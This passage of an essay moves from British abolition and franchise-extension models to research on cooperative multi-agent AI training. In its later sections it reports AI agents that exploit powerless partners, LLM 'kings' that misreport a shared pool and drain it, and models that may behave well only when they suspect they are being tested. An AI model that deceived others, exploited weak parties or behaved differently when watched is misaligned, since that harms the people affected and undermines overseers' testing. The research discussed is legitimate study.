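| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
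| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78% |

The items actually add up to 1.95%. They match the total only without exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave trade.

Most of the loss is trade that Britain gave up, and the patrols themselves cost little. The estimate therefore depends on how much trade Britain would otherwise have had, which nobody can know exactly. Even if people who stop selling other people are not being generous, forgone profit is the right measure of restraint because it shows how much the strong could have gone on taking.

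In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Later, import duties kept out slave-grown sugar and cost British consumers over £5 million a year. In 1846, however, Parliament equalised the duties under public pressure for cheaper sugar. Planters in Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar for the British market, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record set in the 1780s.

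### Was slavery already in decline?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought the moral reasons given for ending the slave trade were mostly a cover for economic ones. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that Britain was turning to industrial capitalism, which no longer needed them. He called the abolitionist campaign "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time".

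Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the trade when British slavery was at the height of its potential, because the public demanded it. The figures in Kaufmann and Pape support this. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, partly because of it, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

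Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis of decline discredited. According to a more measured review in The New York Review of Books, *Econocide* undercut a vital part of the thesis, but Drescher should have separated the colonies' profits more clearly from their structural weaknesses. Drescher has a much stronger case than Williams for 1807. Economic decline is a more plausible influence on the 1833 vote, because by then the British colonies had been losing ground to their rivals for a generation.

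Industry may also have helped abolition in a way that Williams did not emphasise. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, argue that industrialisation gave power to groups with different values and little economic interest in slavery. On this account, the new groups had less to lose from abolition than the planters did, so they could act on their values even if they did not profit.

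### The saints and their allies

Most of the campaign's energy and money came from Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists), but they had very few reliable votes in Parliament. About thirty members of the Commons, mockingly called "the Saints", opposed slavery out of religious conviction. The planters and slave merchants could count on a similar number, so the result depended on the remaining members.

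Kaufmann and Pape attribute the victory to a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two factions vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and did not vote together on anything else, so they had little to trade. But their cause was popular. Many Tories saw abolition as a way to seem responsive without giving more people the vote, and for the Whigs it was the reform that met the least resistance. After 1832 the Dissenters had more direct influence over governments, because they made up about a fifth of the electorate and the gap between the main parties ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote.

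Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that the Dissenters acted mainly out of concern for Africans. Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which oppressed them at home. Many also feared that God would punish England for slavery. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger. The abolitionists' plans for freed people were often condescending, since the plans aimed to produce pious Christians and docile workers.

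Like Bob in Andrew Cohen's example of the dog Rosko, the abolitionists' God was a third party who cared about the weak and had leverage over the strong, so believers had something to fear from mistreating people who couldn't hurt them.

This fear of punishment is different from care, but it makes little sense unless one already thinks the suffering of slaves matters. Kaufmann and Pape may therefore draw the contrast too sharply. A campaigner who pitied the slaves would still have had good reason to talk about the danger to England when addressing a Parliament of landowners. The Sheffield cutlers mentioned the trade's inhumanity.

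### What the enslaved could do

The largest revolt began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the richest French sugar colony. The rebels won emancipation in 1794, later defeated Napoleon's army, and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804 (University of Cambridge, *Abolition of the Atlantic slave trade*). Their leverage was force, which they used to take what nobody would give them.

The Saint-Domingue revolt's effect on Britain is harder to judge. Abolitionists used it as a warning of what slavery led to, but it also frightened slave owners elsewhere into making even fewer concessions, according to The Irish Times' *How slaves ended slavery*. Parliament didn't end the British trade until 1807, sixteen years after the revolt began, when the danger of revolution at home seemed to have passed. That timing doesn't suggest that fear of slaves was the main reason for the Act.

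The case that revolts drove abolition is stronger for 1833. On 25 December 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and the strike grew into a rising of 20,000 to 60,000 of the island's 300,000 slaves. Age of Revolutions' *Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) argues that such struggles in the colonies won emancipation, and that British abolitionism served as useful propaganda. About 900 enslaved people and fourteen planters had died by the time the authorities crushed the rising, according to Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*. The authorities hanged the rising's leader, Samuel Sharpe, in May 1832, and a week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider how to end slavery.

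Leon-Ablan tested whether revolts changed votes in Parliament in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (2024). For each of 192 English and Welsh boroughs, the study counts the residents who owned slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832. Boroughs with more such owners were more likely to have a member of Parliament who sided with the abolitionists in 1833. Leon-Ablan estimates that revolts account for about 40 of these boroughs' votes.

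The proposed explanation is that revolts made slaves a worse investment. After a large revolt in Jamaica, slave prices fell, exports dropped, and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. Owners in Britain, who already found it hard to sell their slaves, then had more reason to accept the government's buyout. If so, the revolts worked by lowering the owners' disagreement point, which was the value of keeping their slaves if they refused the buyout.

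These results come from an unfinished draft and have weaknesses. The emancipation bill passed its main vote unopposed, so Leon-Ablan relied on seven votes about its terms, all of which the abolitionists lost. The study also uses colonies without large revolts as a check, since owning slaves there should have had no effect. But the estimated effect for St Vincent, one of these colonies, was about as large as for Jamaica, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

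Revolts also influenced British opinion. William Wilberforce and other abolitionists cited the risings in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica to argue for better treatment and then for abolition, according to History Today's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*. The Jamaican rebels were defeated, but their revolt gave their allies in Britain a stronger argument. Planters' militias killed hundreds of people afterwards and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public.

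### Why rulers might give away the vote

The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave more of the middle class the vote, which produced the large reforming majority in the Parliament that ended slavery. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, opposed universal suffrage and said the aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) builds a model on this idea. A rich elite rules over a poor majority. In some years the poor can revolt and take over the economy, though the revolt destroys part of it. The elite would lose everything, so it wants to buy them off. It can tax itself and give the poor the money, but they know that the payments will stop once the danger passes, so they may revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set taxes every year.

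Let y be a poor person's yearly income without payments, T the largest payment the elite can make in a year, and r the yearly income of a poor person after a revolution. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. If the poor can revolt now, they will receive T this year, but in later years only with probability q. Payments alone prevent a revolution if

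y + T[1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ r.

Suppose that y = 10, T = 5, r = 13 and β = 0.9. Democracy gives the poor 15 a year, which is more than the 13 they would get from revolution. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the elite's payments are worth only 10.95 a year on average, so the elite has to share power. If a revolt is possible in six years out of ten, the payments are worth 13.2, and the elite can keep the vote to itself. The threshold is about q = 0.56.

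A poor majority that can revolt often is less likely to get the vote, because it can force the elite to keep redistributing money without it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got real democracy. In Britain and France the poor were less organised and could rarely threaten revolt, so they needed a concession that would last after the threat had passed. The vote gave them leverage at every election.

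The model treats the poor as a single player. It assumes that they can deny a share of the gains to anyone who stays out of the revolution, and it ignores the difficulty of getting everyone to act at once. Real protesters risk prison or death for a benefit that others will share, and people who confront a bully in a forager band face the same problem. Bowles argues that elites rarely conceded universal suffrage without a fight, and that ordinary people won it partly because many were willing to make sacrifices for people outside their own families. No country except New Zealand had universal suffrage before the twentieth century. During the First World War and just after it, nine European countries gave the vote to all men, and most of these countries included women. Governments had just asked millions of men without a vote to fight for them, so these men could withhold military service as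 well as obedience at home.

### Where the theory fits badly

The Reform Act of 1832 is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples, but it doesn't fit their model well. It left about six in seven adult men without a vote. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority is no use to them, because the elite can still break its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model. In that version, the elite might have divided its opponents by satisfying only some of them, rather than making a credible promise to the poor.

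The Chartists, a mass movement that demanded the vote for all men, held a huge demonstration in London in 1848, but Parliament did not give all men the vote until seventy years later. A defender of the theory could reply that the threat was not serious enough, but the theory can't be tested if we judge how serious a threat was by whether the elite gave way.

Party rivalry mattered too. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one in 1867. Some historians think he hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Act added far more voters in the towns than in the Conservative countryside, and that the Conservatives lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable after riots in Hyde Park and wanted to control its details. This is plausible, but even if fear of unrest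 put reform on the agenda, rivalry still affected its terms.

Women's suffrage is the clearest exception. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they could have started a revolution. They attribute the reforms of 1918 and 1928 mostly to changed attitudes towards women, and argue that they cost the rich little because giving women the vote would not redistribute much wealth. Hume's remark that women could divide the confederacy of men fits this case better than a theory of revolt.

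The model also assumes that democracy makes the rich pay more. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), a later paper by Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues, describes the evidence on this as "full of contradictory results", partly because the rich can capture a democracy. If elites expected to do so, they gave up less by extending the vote than it seemed.

### Divisions among the strong

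The people on the slave ships had almost no leverage over Parliament when it banned the trade in 1807. The ban came about because a minority of Britons, whose support the ruling parties wanted, cared about the captives or at least feared God's judgment over their treatment. By 1833, when Parliament voted to abolish slavery, revolts had given the slaves some leverage of their own, but the owners still had enough power to demand compensation. Most men who gained the vote did so mainly through leverage, while changed attitudes probably mattered more for women.

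Some of the strong cared about the weak, but this helped only when the rest of the strong couldn't ignore those who cared. The United States had devoted abolitionists too, but its slave owners were far richer and more powerful than the West Indian planters, and it took a civil war to defeat them. In Britain the planters were politically weak, most of the losses fell overseas, and two parties competed for the same approval. The enslaved benefited from that competition, though it was largely about who should govern England.

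It also helped that everyone involved was human. Britons could recognise the fear and grief of people on a slave ship because they had such feelings themselves. Enslaved people could argue their own case in words that Britons understood, and many had joined the same churches. So when planters burned chapels in Jamaica, Dissenters in Britain saw an attack on fellow believers. According to Kaufmann and Pape, 95% of British Methodists signed in the petition drive of 1833.

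## Training AI agents together to make them cooperative

The Britons who campaigned against the slave trade had learned whom to pity and what others expected of them by living among other people. AI developers can try to give their systems a similar history through multi-agent training, in which an agent's rewards depend on what other agents do. *Alignment is social* argues that getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others is the basic alignment problem of human societies, and that AI developers can learn from how societies deal with it. Some researchers would rather copy what evolution produced in the human brain, while others want to recreate the conditions that produced it and let agents learn for themselves.

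### Copying the brain's social mechanisms

Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* is among the proposals to copy the mechanisms behind human prosocial behavior into AI. Many plans for safe AI leave some decisions to a human. In one, two AI systems debate a question and a person judges which has won. Hardly anyone would want a psychopath as the judge, so Berg infers that our trust in the judge rests on prosocial mechanisms that most brains share. Under the proposal, researchers would first combine findings from neuroscience, especially mathematical models of social choices, into an account of how these mechanisms work, then build refined versions into AI systems that learn from rewards. If this succeeded, the human judge might no longer be necessary.

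An obvious objection is that human brains also produce envy and hatred. Berg would leave out envy, but doubts that the good can always be separated from the bad, since a mind that loves its neighbour may hate whoever kills the neighbour. Berg relies more on people's ability to notice faults in their own values, and wants to copy that too. The history of abolition suggests that this ability is not enough by itself, since most Britons thought slavery immoral decades before many of them acted against it.

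The plan also lacks a known method for its second step. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, whose work Berg built on, still calls it an unsolved problem to work out what code would give an AI good prosocial motivations.

One commenter under Berg's post thought the plan neglected the thirty to fifty years an adult has spent negotiating with other people, being judged by them, and giving and receiving care, and that this experience would be very hard to reproduce. Berg replied that young children and even chimpanzees help others without such a history, so experience probably fine-tunes mechanisms that are already there. Another commenter suggested studying the conditions in which people become prosocial, because developers may have more control over an AI's training conditions than over the details of its algorithms.

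### Softmax and "organic alignment"

Softmax, a company Emmett Shear founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, works on those conditions. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment" as what happens when individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. For example, liver cells and muscle cells do different work, but both serve the health of the body. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Softmax objects that the person or the rules may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter.

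Softmax wants to start with small groups of agents that learn to align with each other in simple simulated worlds. Groups that succeed would act as larger agents and form groups of their own, and humans would join once the agents were capable enough.

This order is a weakness because, by Softmax's own account, organic alignment arises from mutual dependence, and the agents may not need humans for anything by the time humans join. The comparison with cells doesn't help much either, because a body's cells carry nearly the same genes and most can leave descendants only through the body's eggs or sperm. Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail as it does in cancer, and thinks a group needs something like an immune system. But unlike a tumour, which never becomes more capable than the body it grows in, an AI might become more capable than the people around it.

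Softmax has published little that would test the idea. It built a benchmark game, Cogs vs Clips, that scored each team as a whole so that its members had to cooperate. It has since retired the game's software package in favour of a platform called Coworld, according to PyPI's *cogames*. On Coworld, people enter their coding agents in ranked leagues of multiplayer games. Judging by their titles, the eight pieces listed in Softmax's *Essays and research* are essays rather than reports of experiments. The two newest, from October 2026, discuss where trust in AI systems comes from and survey the main approaches to alignment.

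*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) comes closest to addressing how agents treat the weak. It discusses a poll in which everyone privately presses a button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is always safe, but some people, such as small children, will press blue without thinking, and only a blue majority can save them. Agarwal reports that language models often choose blue when they answer quickly, and more often choose red when they reason at length or have been trained heavily on formal problems. Small changes in wording also change the answers, so the results only tentatively suggest that reasoning can weaken a cooperative habit.

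Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which would train agents in settings where they have to bargain, form coalitions, maintain a reputation and repair broken trust. Most of these tasks teach an agent to deal with parties that have leverage. Agarwal acknowledges the problem, noting that human societies had all of this and still produced slavery and factory farming, and that humans may someday be the "vulnerable cooperators". The essay doesn't explain how the training would lead agents to protect a party with nothing to offer.

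### Agents that evolved to value each other's apples

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), by Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, shows in detail how such training can create a motive. Its agents were small neural networks that moved around a grid. They were far simpler than today's language models, but the system contained the main elements of Bowles's theory.

In one of its two games, Cleanup, five agents eat apples from an orchard beside a river. The apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean, and an agent earns nothing for cleaning. In the other game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy agents can strip a patch so bare that nothing grows there again.

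The agents changed in two ways. During its lifetime, each agent learned which actions brought it the most reward. Across generations, selection changed what counted as a reward. Agent i's total reward was

apples eaten by i + u(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄, f₅),

where f₁ to f₅ stand for the recent rewards of the five players, or, in another version, the rewards they could expect. The function u was a tiny neural network, and it evolved by copying and mutation.

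Suppose that cleaning for a minute grows five apples, of which the cleaner will eat one, while picking for a minute yields two. A selfish agent picks. If u adds half an apple for every apple that another player eats, cleaning is worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the agent cleans. (These figures are invented, and the networks that evolved were more complicated and differed between the two games.)

The agent that cleans eats fewer apples than its neighbours, so generosity was a disadvantage here, as usual. When Jane Wang and colleagues matched agents at random and copied those that had eaten the most, cooperation remained poor. Cooperation improved when they matched cooperative agents with each other, but they had to decide in advance how to measure cooperativeness.

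The other solution was to give all five players in a game the same reward network. The network was selected based on how many apples the whole group ate, while each agent's learned behaviour was selected based on how many apples that agent ate. This worked about as well as matching and did not require measuring which agents were cooperative.

Price's equation explains why. If all five players share a network, their motives don't vary within the group, so altruists have no selfish groupmates to outcompete them. In effect, F_ST for motives is 1, far above any estimate for the genes of forager groups. The system therefore shows that designers can create conditions that were never available to our ancestors, not that human groups could have evolved altruism in this way.

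The inputs to u include the players' rewards but nothing about anyone's strength, so the evolved motive could not depend directly on whether a neighbour was able to retaliate. If u rewarded an agent for its neighbours' apples, it would also reward the agent for the apples of a neighbour too weak to clean or fight, which would be a simple form of care. But the experiment didn't include a weak neighbour, since all five players had the same abilities and any of them could let the river fill with waste.

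### Agents that respond to their partners

Much other work has tried to build agents whose cooperation depends on what the partner does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that, like a generous tit-for-tat player, start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to cooperation afterwards. These qualities protect the agent from exploiters but don't stop it from exploiting a partner who never responds.

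In later work, agents also learned to influence how their partners learn, a technique called opponent shaping. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, which discusses a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues, points out that an agent can use it to bring about cooperation or to extort others. Training two such agents together may lead them to cooperate because each can put pressure on the other, but a partner that can't apply pressure lacks this protection against extortion.

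*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies cooperation between agents that work out during play what kind of partner they face. This ability helps an agent trust the right partners, but it could also help the agent notice that a partner cannot harm it.

Agents that cooperate with familiar partners may not cooperate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which language-model agents met new partners in situations ranging from negotiations to collective action problems. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The models in that contest are now old, but researchers set out to teach agents persuasion in a 2026 experiment.

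### One trained agent among four others

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, asked whether one cooperative agent could make its teammates cooperate too, an effect they call "alignment propagation". They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). If both teams play Black, each gains three points, and if both play Red, each loses three. If only one plays Red, it gains six and the other loses six. The fifth round counts three times, the eighth five times and the tenth ten times, so the last round, after which nobody can retaliate, carries 40% of the points.

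The training used imitation instead of rewards. A large model, Kimi-K2, produced example speeches from 10,000 games. It was told to consider everyone's welfare, respond to its teammates' arguments, and keep cooperating even if the other team exploited it. Hsing and colleagues discarded examples that relied on retaliation and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the rest. They chose Qwen3-14B because it scored worst of the seven models they tried. They call the trained agent a "seed".

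In stories that the training had not included, such as a trade war, teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no seeds, 62.2% with one and 95.6% with five. Hsing and colleagues also trained other agents on general reasoning problems instead. Teams with five of those agents cooperated in only 31% of rounds, so the increase depended on the content of the training examples.

They also tested whether the seeds' arguments mattered, by letting them announce their vote but not explain it.

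| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation when seeds could argue | Cooperation when they could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The first two rows are the best evidence of persuasion, because three seeds can outvote the rest of the team without persuading anyone. Some of the effect also remained when Hsing and colleagues replaced the only seed in teams that had become highly cooperative. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the level of teams that had never had a seed.

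The opponent's behavior matters for the question of leverage. Hsing and colleagues state that the opponent in their main experiments defects in every round. Against it, a team that cooperates by always playing Black loses 150 points, while a team that defects by always playing Red loses 75, so cooperating would be a sacrifice for a partner that never reciprocates. But some results don't fit this description. Teams with three silent seeds had a cooperation rate of 50% and a joint score of zero with their opponents. If they had played Red in half the rounds against a constant defector, the two teams would have lost at least 30 points between them. Either the rate covers both teams' choices or the opponent sometimes cooperated, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation went unreciprocated.

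### How far the training carried over

One seed also raised cooperation among four agents based on another company's model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from about 65% to 92%. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B was harder to influence. Its cooperation rose from 36–46% to 52–79%, depending on the story. In a game where players choose how much to contribute to a common fund, untrained agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 without seeds to 73.4 with four seeds.

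The most demanding test was Sugarscape, a simulation of a hundred agents on a grid. Each agent needs sugar and spice to survive but uses up one of them much faster, so it has to trade with its neighbours. Either side can break an agreement. Hsing and colleagues compared an all-trained population with an untrained one, and instructed both to exploit others. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters, against 21.6% for the untrained ones. Of the agents that died, 85% of the trained ones died of old age rather than hunger, compared with 13% of the untrained ones.

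This shows that the training carried over to a very different game, even when the agents' instructions went against it. It doesn't show that cooperation spread, because every agent in the successful population had been trained. Hsing and colleagues tested whether it spreads in a separate experiment, mixing trained agents with untrained ones that had neutral instructions. Trained and untrained agents completed 76% to 83% of their trades with each other. But untrained agents completed only 30% to 35% of trades among themselves when up to two fifths of the population was trained, about the same as with no trained agents. When half was trained, they completed 38% overall, rising to 55% late in the simulation.

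The same method can spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for Red, the defecting choice, and placed it among untrained LLaMA agents, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Cooperation may therefore be easy to undo in agents that are easily persuaded to cooperate.

The agents in Sugarscape also had good reason to treat each other well. An agent with plenty of sugar but no spice would starve if its neighbours refused to trade, so every partner had some leverage. The trained agents lived longer partly because they stopped cheating the neighbours they needed.

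### Two rules that earn the same reward

An agent trained only with partners who can retaliate might come to care about them, or it might learn to cooperate only with those who can punish it for defecting. The theory that fairness depends on rough equality predicts that this training can produce the second rule, and that the agent will then stop behaving well when it meets someone powerless.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why we can't distinguish the two rules by their rewards. Mutual cooperation yields 3 per round, and cheating a cooperator yields 5. The table gives the agent's payoff per round with a partner that cooperates until someone cheats it, and with a helpless partner that always cooperates.

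| Partner | Agent cooperates with everyone | Agent cooperates only with those who can retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Can retaliate | 3 | 3 |
| Helpless | 3 | 5 |

If the training includes only partners of the first kind, both rules earn 3 in every round. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour earns more, so it does not push the agent toward either rule. Which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as its earlier training and which rule is easier to learn.

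Adding helpless partners to the training makes the problem worse if the agent's reward is still its own payoff, because the agent is rewarded for exploiting them, as in the second row. To solve the problem this way, the designers would also have to reward the agent for its partner's gains, with a weight of at least two thirds, as in the single-round case earlier.

An agent that can't tell which partners are helpless may still treat them well. Suppose that there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and that a partner who retaliates does so for good, leaving both players with 1 per round. An agent that always defects then averages 1.4 per round against such partners and 5 against helpless ones. If h is the share of helpless partners, always defecting pays better only if

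1.4(1 − h) + 5h > 3,

which means that h must be greater than about 44%. Below that share, it is safer to cooperate with everyone. The helpless benefit because the agent might mistake them for someone dangerous. This protection disappears once the agent becomes good at judging its partners, so a more capable agent could behave worse without any change in its motives.

A commenter on Berg's post had a similar worry. They thought the saying that power corrupts suggests human social instincts are not very stable when someone's capabilities grow, and they proposed using simulations to find out where those instincts fail.

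### A test with partners who can never repay

A direct test would start with four copies of the same model. The first would train only with partners that can retaliate, and its reward would be its own payoff. The second would have the same partners, but its reward would include their gains. The third would also meet helpless partners during training. The fourth would train on unrelated problems, like the control agents in Hsing's experiment, to show what the model does without any social training.

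All four would then play an unfamiliar game with new partners. The researchers would vary separately whether a partner can repay kindness and whether it can punish harm. The most important partner could do neither and would have no allies. No other agent would learn how it was treated, and there would be no later round. The people Cox's kings faced were in much the same position.

Kindness in this test would mean little if the agent had failed to notice that its partner was helpless. The researchers should therefore ask the agent to predict what its partner will do if mistreated, and count only the trials in which it answers correctly. They should also gradually raise the reward for mistreatment to measure how much the agent values its partner's points. An agent that gives up two points to save its partner from losing three, but won't give up three, values each of its partner's points at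 between two thirds and one of its own.

To test for mere habit, the researchers could compare how much the agent gives up for a partner that can suffer a loss with how much it gives up to raise a number that stands for nobody's welfare. An agent that cares should give up more for the partner. One that has only learned to pick whatever option looks cooperative might give up points for the number too. The researchers could also start with a partner that can retaliate and take that power away halfway through, while the agent watches. If the agent then behaves worse, the partner's power to retaliate was probably restraining it.

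Even in a well-run test, the agent may suspect that people are watching. Developers can retrain or shut down a model that behaves badly, which gives them leverage over it on the weak partner's behalf, as Bob had over Jane on behalf of his dog Rosko. Good behaviour in the test might then show only that the agent takes its developers into account. Researchers could try to make the situation look real, but they can't be sure they have succeeded, and a more capable model is harder to fool.

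Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind. Hsing's experiment was a partial one, since the training examples included opponents that never cooperated, and the filter removed reasoning based on retaliation. But an opponent that defects in every round isn't helpless, because it does harm each time. The experiment also didn't compare agents trained with and without powerless partners. Jane Wang's system would be an easy place to start. Researchers could add a sixth player that eats apples but can't clean the river or strip the orchard, and see whether the others leave any apples for it.

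### Reasons to expect more than a conditional rule

A disposition can extend beyond the conditions that produced it. People adopt strangers' children, for example, and the second movers in Papua New Guinea returned money to partners who could not punish them. Hsing's seeds learned from speeches about votes and then traded more honestly in a game about food. If training among equals produces a general habit of taking others' interests into account, that habit may extend to the weak.

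This reply is plausible, but it gives no assurance about any particular agent. The leaders in Bendahan's study had also grown up among people who could hold them to account, and many became more selfish when the experimenters gave them more followers. Some human dispositions extend to the powerless and others don't, and we can't tell which kind an agent has from its good conduct among equals.

AI developers have an advantage over natural selection because they choose the partners and the rewards. They can reward an agent for helping someone useless to it, which selection rarely does outside the family, and they can keep doing so for as long as they control the training. Jane Wang and colleagues went further and built agents whose motive to help did not take a partner's strength as an input. But developers have to choose the right reward. A collective score like the one in Cogs vs Clips gives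 an agent reason to help only teammates who add to it. If developers instead reward the measured welfare of others, an agent may learn to improve the measurement without improving anyone's life.

Jane Wang's agents started from nothing, but language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which praises people who protect the weak and condemns those who abuse them. In Hsing's experiment, untrained LLaMA agents cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds before they met a seed. When a conditional rule and a caring one earn the same reward, this background may make a model more likely to learn the caring one. But it differs between models, as Qwen's 24.8% shows, and human writing also includes the planters' defences of slavery. Later training that rewards an agent mainly for winning could weaken any concern for the weak it learned from this writing, and testing it only with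 partners who can retaliate might not reveal the loss.

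## Groups of language-model agents, with and without a ruler

Cox's kings could take whatever other people had left in a common fund. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave language models the same power in a simulation called SovSim. The models had no special training in cooperation.

Each group consists of four copies of one model, which share a pool of $120. In every round each agent may take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. The game lasts up to twelve rounds, and the agents know this. A full pool recovers completely if the group takes no more than $60 in a round, or $15 each.

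An agent's payoff in a round is

(what it took)/3 + (what everyone left in the pool)/4.

Within a single round, the agents therefore have the same incentives as the players in Cox's games.

In the first version, all four agents are equals and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after three "workers", and has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" moves last, after three "peasants", and has no limit. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may misreport it.

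Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models and counted a run as surviving if it reached the twelfth round. The table gives the number of surviving runs out of five.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
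| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Borah reports a fall in survival of "up to 87.3%", which is the average across eleven models in the harshest version, where a king could misreport. Eight of the models lost all their surviving runs, a fall of 100%. The fall was 80% for o3 and 40% each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The average fall was 34.5% under a boss and 72.7% under an honest king.

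GPT-5's groups show why the limit on the boss mattered. The boss took close to $30 in almost every round, but the workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total below $60. The boss earned about $26 a round and each worker about $19. The pool survived because the weaker agents settled for less, as Barry would have expected. Under a king, GPT-5's peasants took almost $16 each in the first round and the king took almost $26, so the pool began to shrink at once. In their written reasoning, the peasants often treated restraint as pointless when the king could take the rest. The king's power did damage partly because of what the peasants expected him to do, as it had with people.

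The power to misreport added less than it appears to in the table. Among the six models Borah studied most closely, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually too low, so that the peasants would take less. But the prompt had told them the figure did not need to be true, so this is weak evidence that they would deceive anyone without that suggestion. Misreporting gave these kings a larger share of the pool but did not clearly make it run out sooner.

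### Would a selfish king destroy the pool?

The last mover's incentives explain all this only within a single round, where a king gains by taking more and nobody can stop him. Over repeated rounds, he can earn more by taking less. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes everything, he gets $28 and the game is over. If he takes $24, he gets $23, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool. By doing this for eleven rounds and taking everything in the twelfth, he ends up with $281.

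A selfish king who plans ahead will therefore preserve the pool until the last round, provided the peasants also hold back. The o4-mini peasants took about $27 each in the first round, which would have shrunk the pool even if the king had taken nothing. Incentives can explain why a king would empty the pool at the end, but most of the kings ruined it within a few rounds and earned far less than they could have. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about $73 of the $76 available in the first round.

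These models could do the necessary arithmetic, but several didn't apply it as kings. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable amount every time, and all six models tested chose the more profitable long-term plan in at least 92% of questions. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the results hardly changed, so these two models were probably not playing a tyrant.

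Some of the good behaviour among equals may have been luck. An agent that picks a moderate number between $0 and $30 will often pick $15, which happens to be the sustainable share. A king who picks a moderate share of $84 takes $42, far more than the pool can sustain. This can't explain the kings who took nearly everything, but it may mean the equals had less good judgment than their results suggest.

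### The last round

In the twelfth round, the others can no longer affect the king, so this round is the closest SovSim comes to testing whether he cares about them. Each dollar he takes then gains him about 8 cents net and costs the peasants 75 cents in total. A king who valued the peasants' payoffs more than one ninth as much as his own would take nothing.

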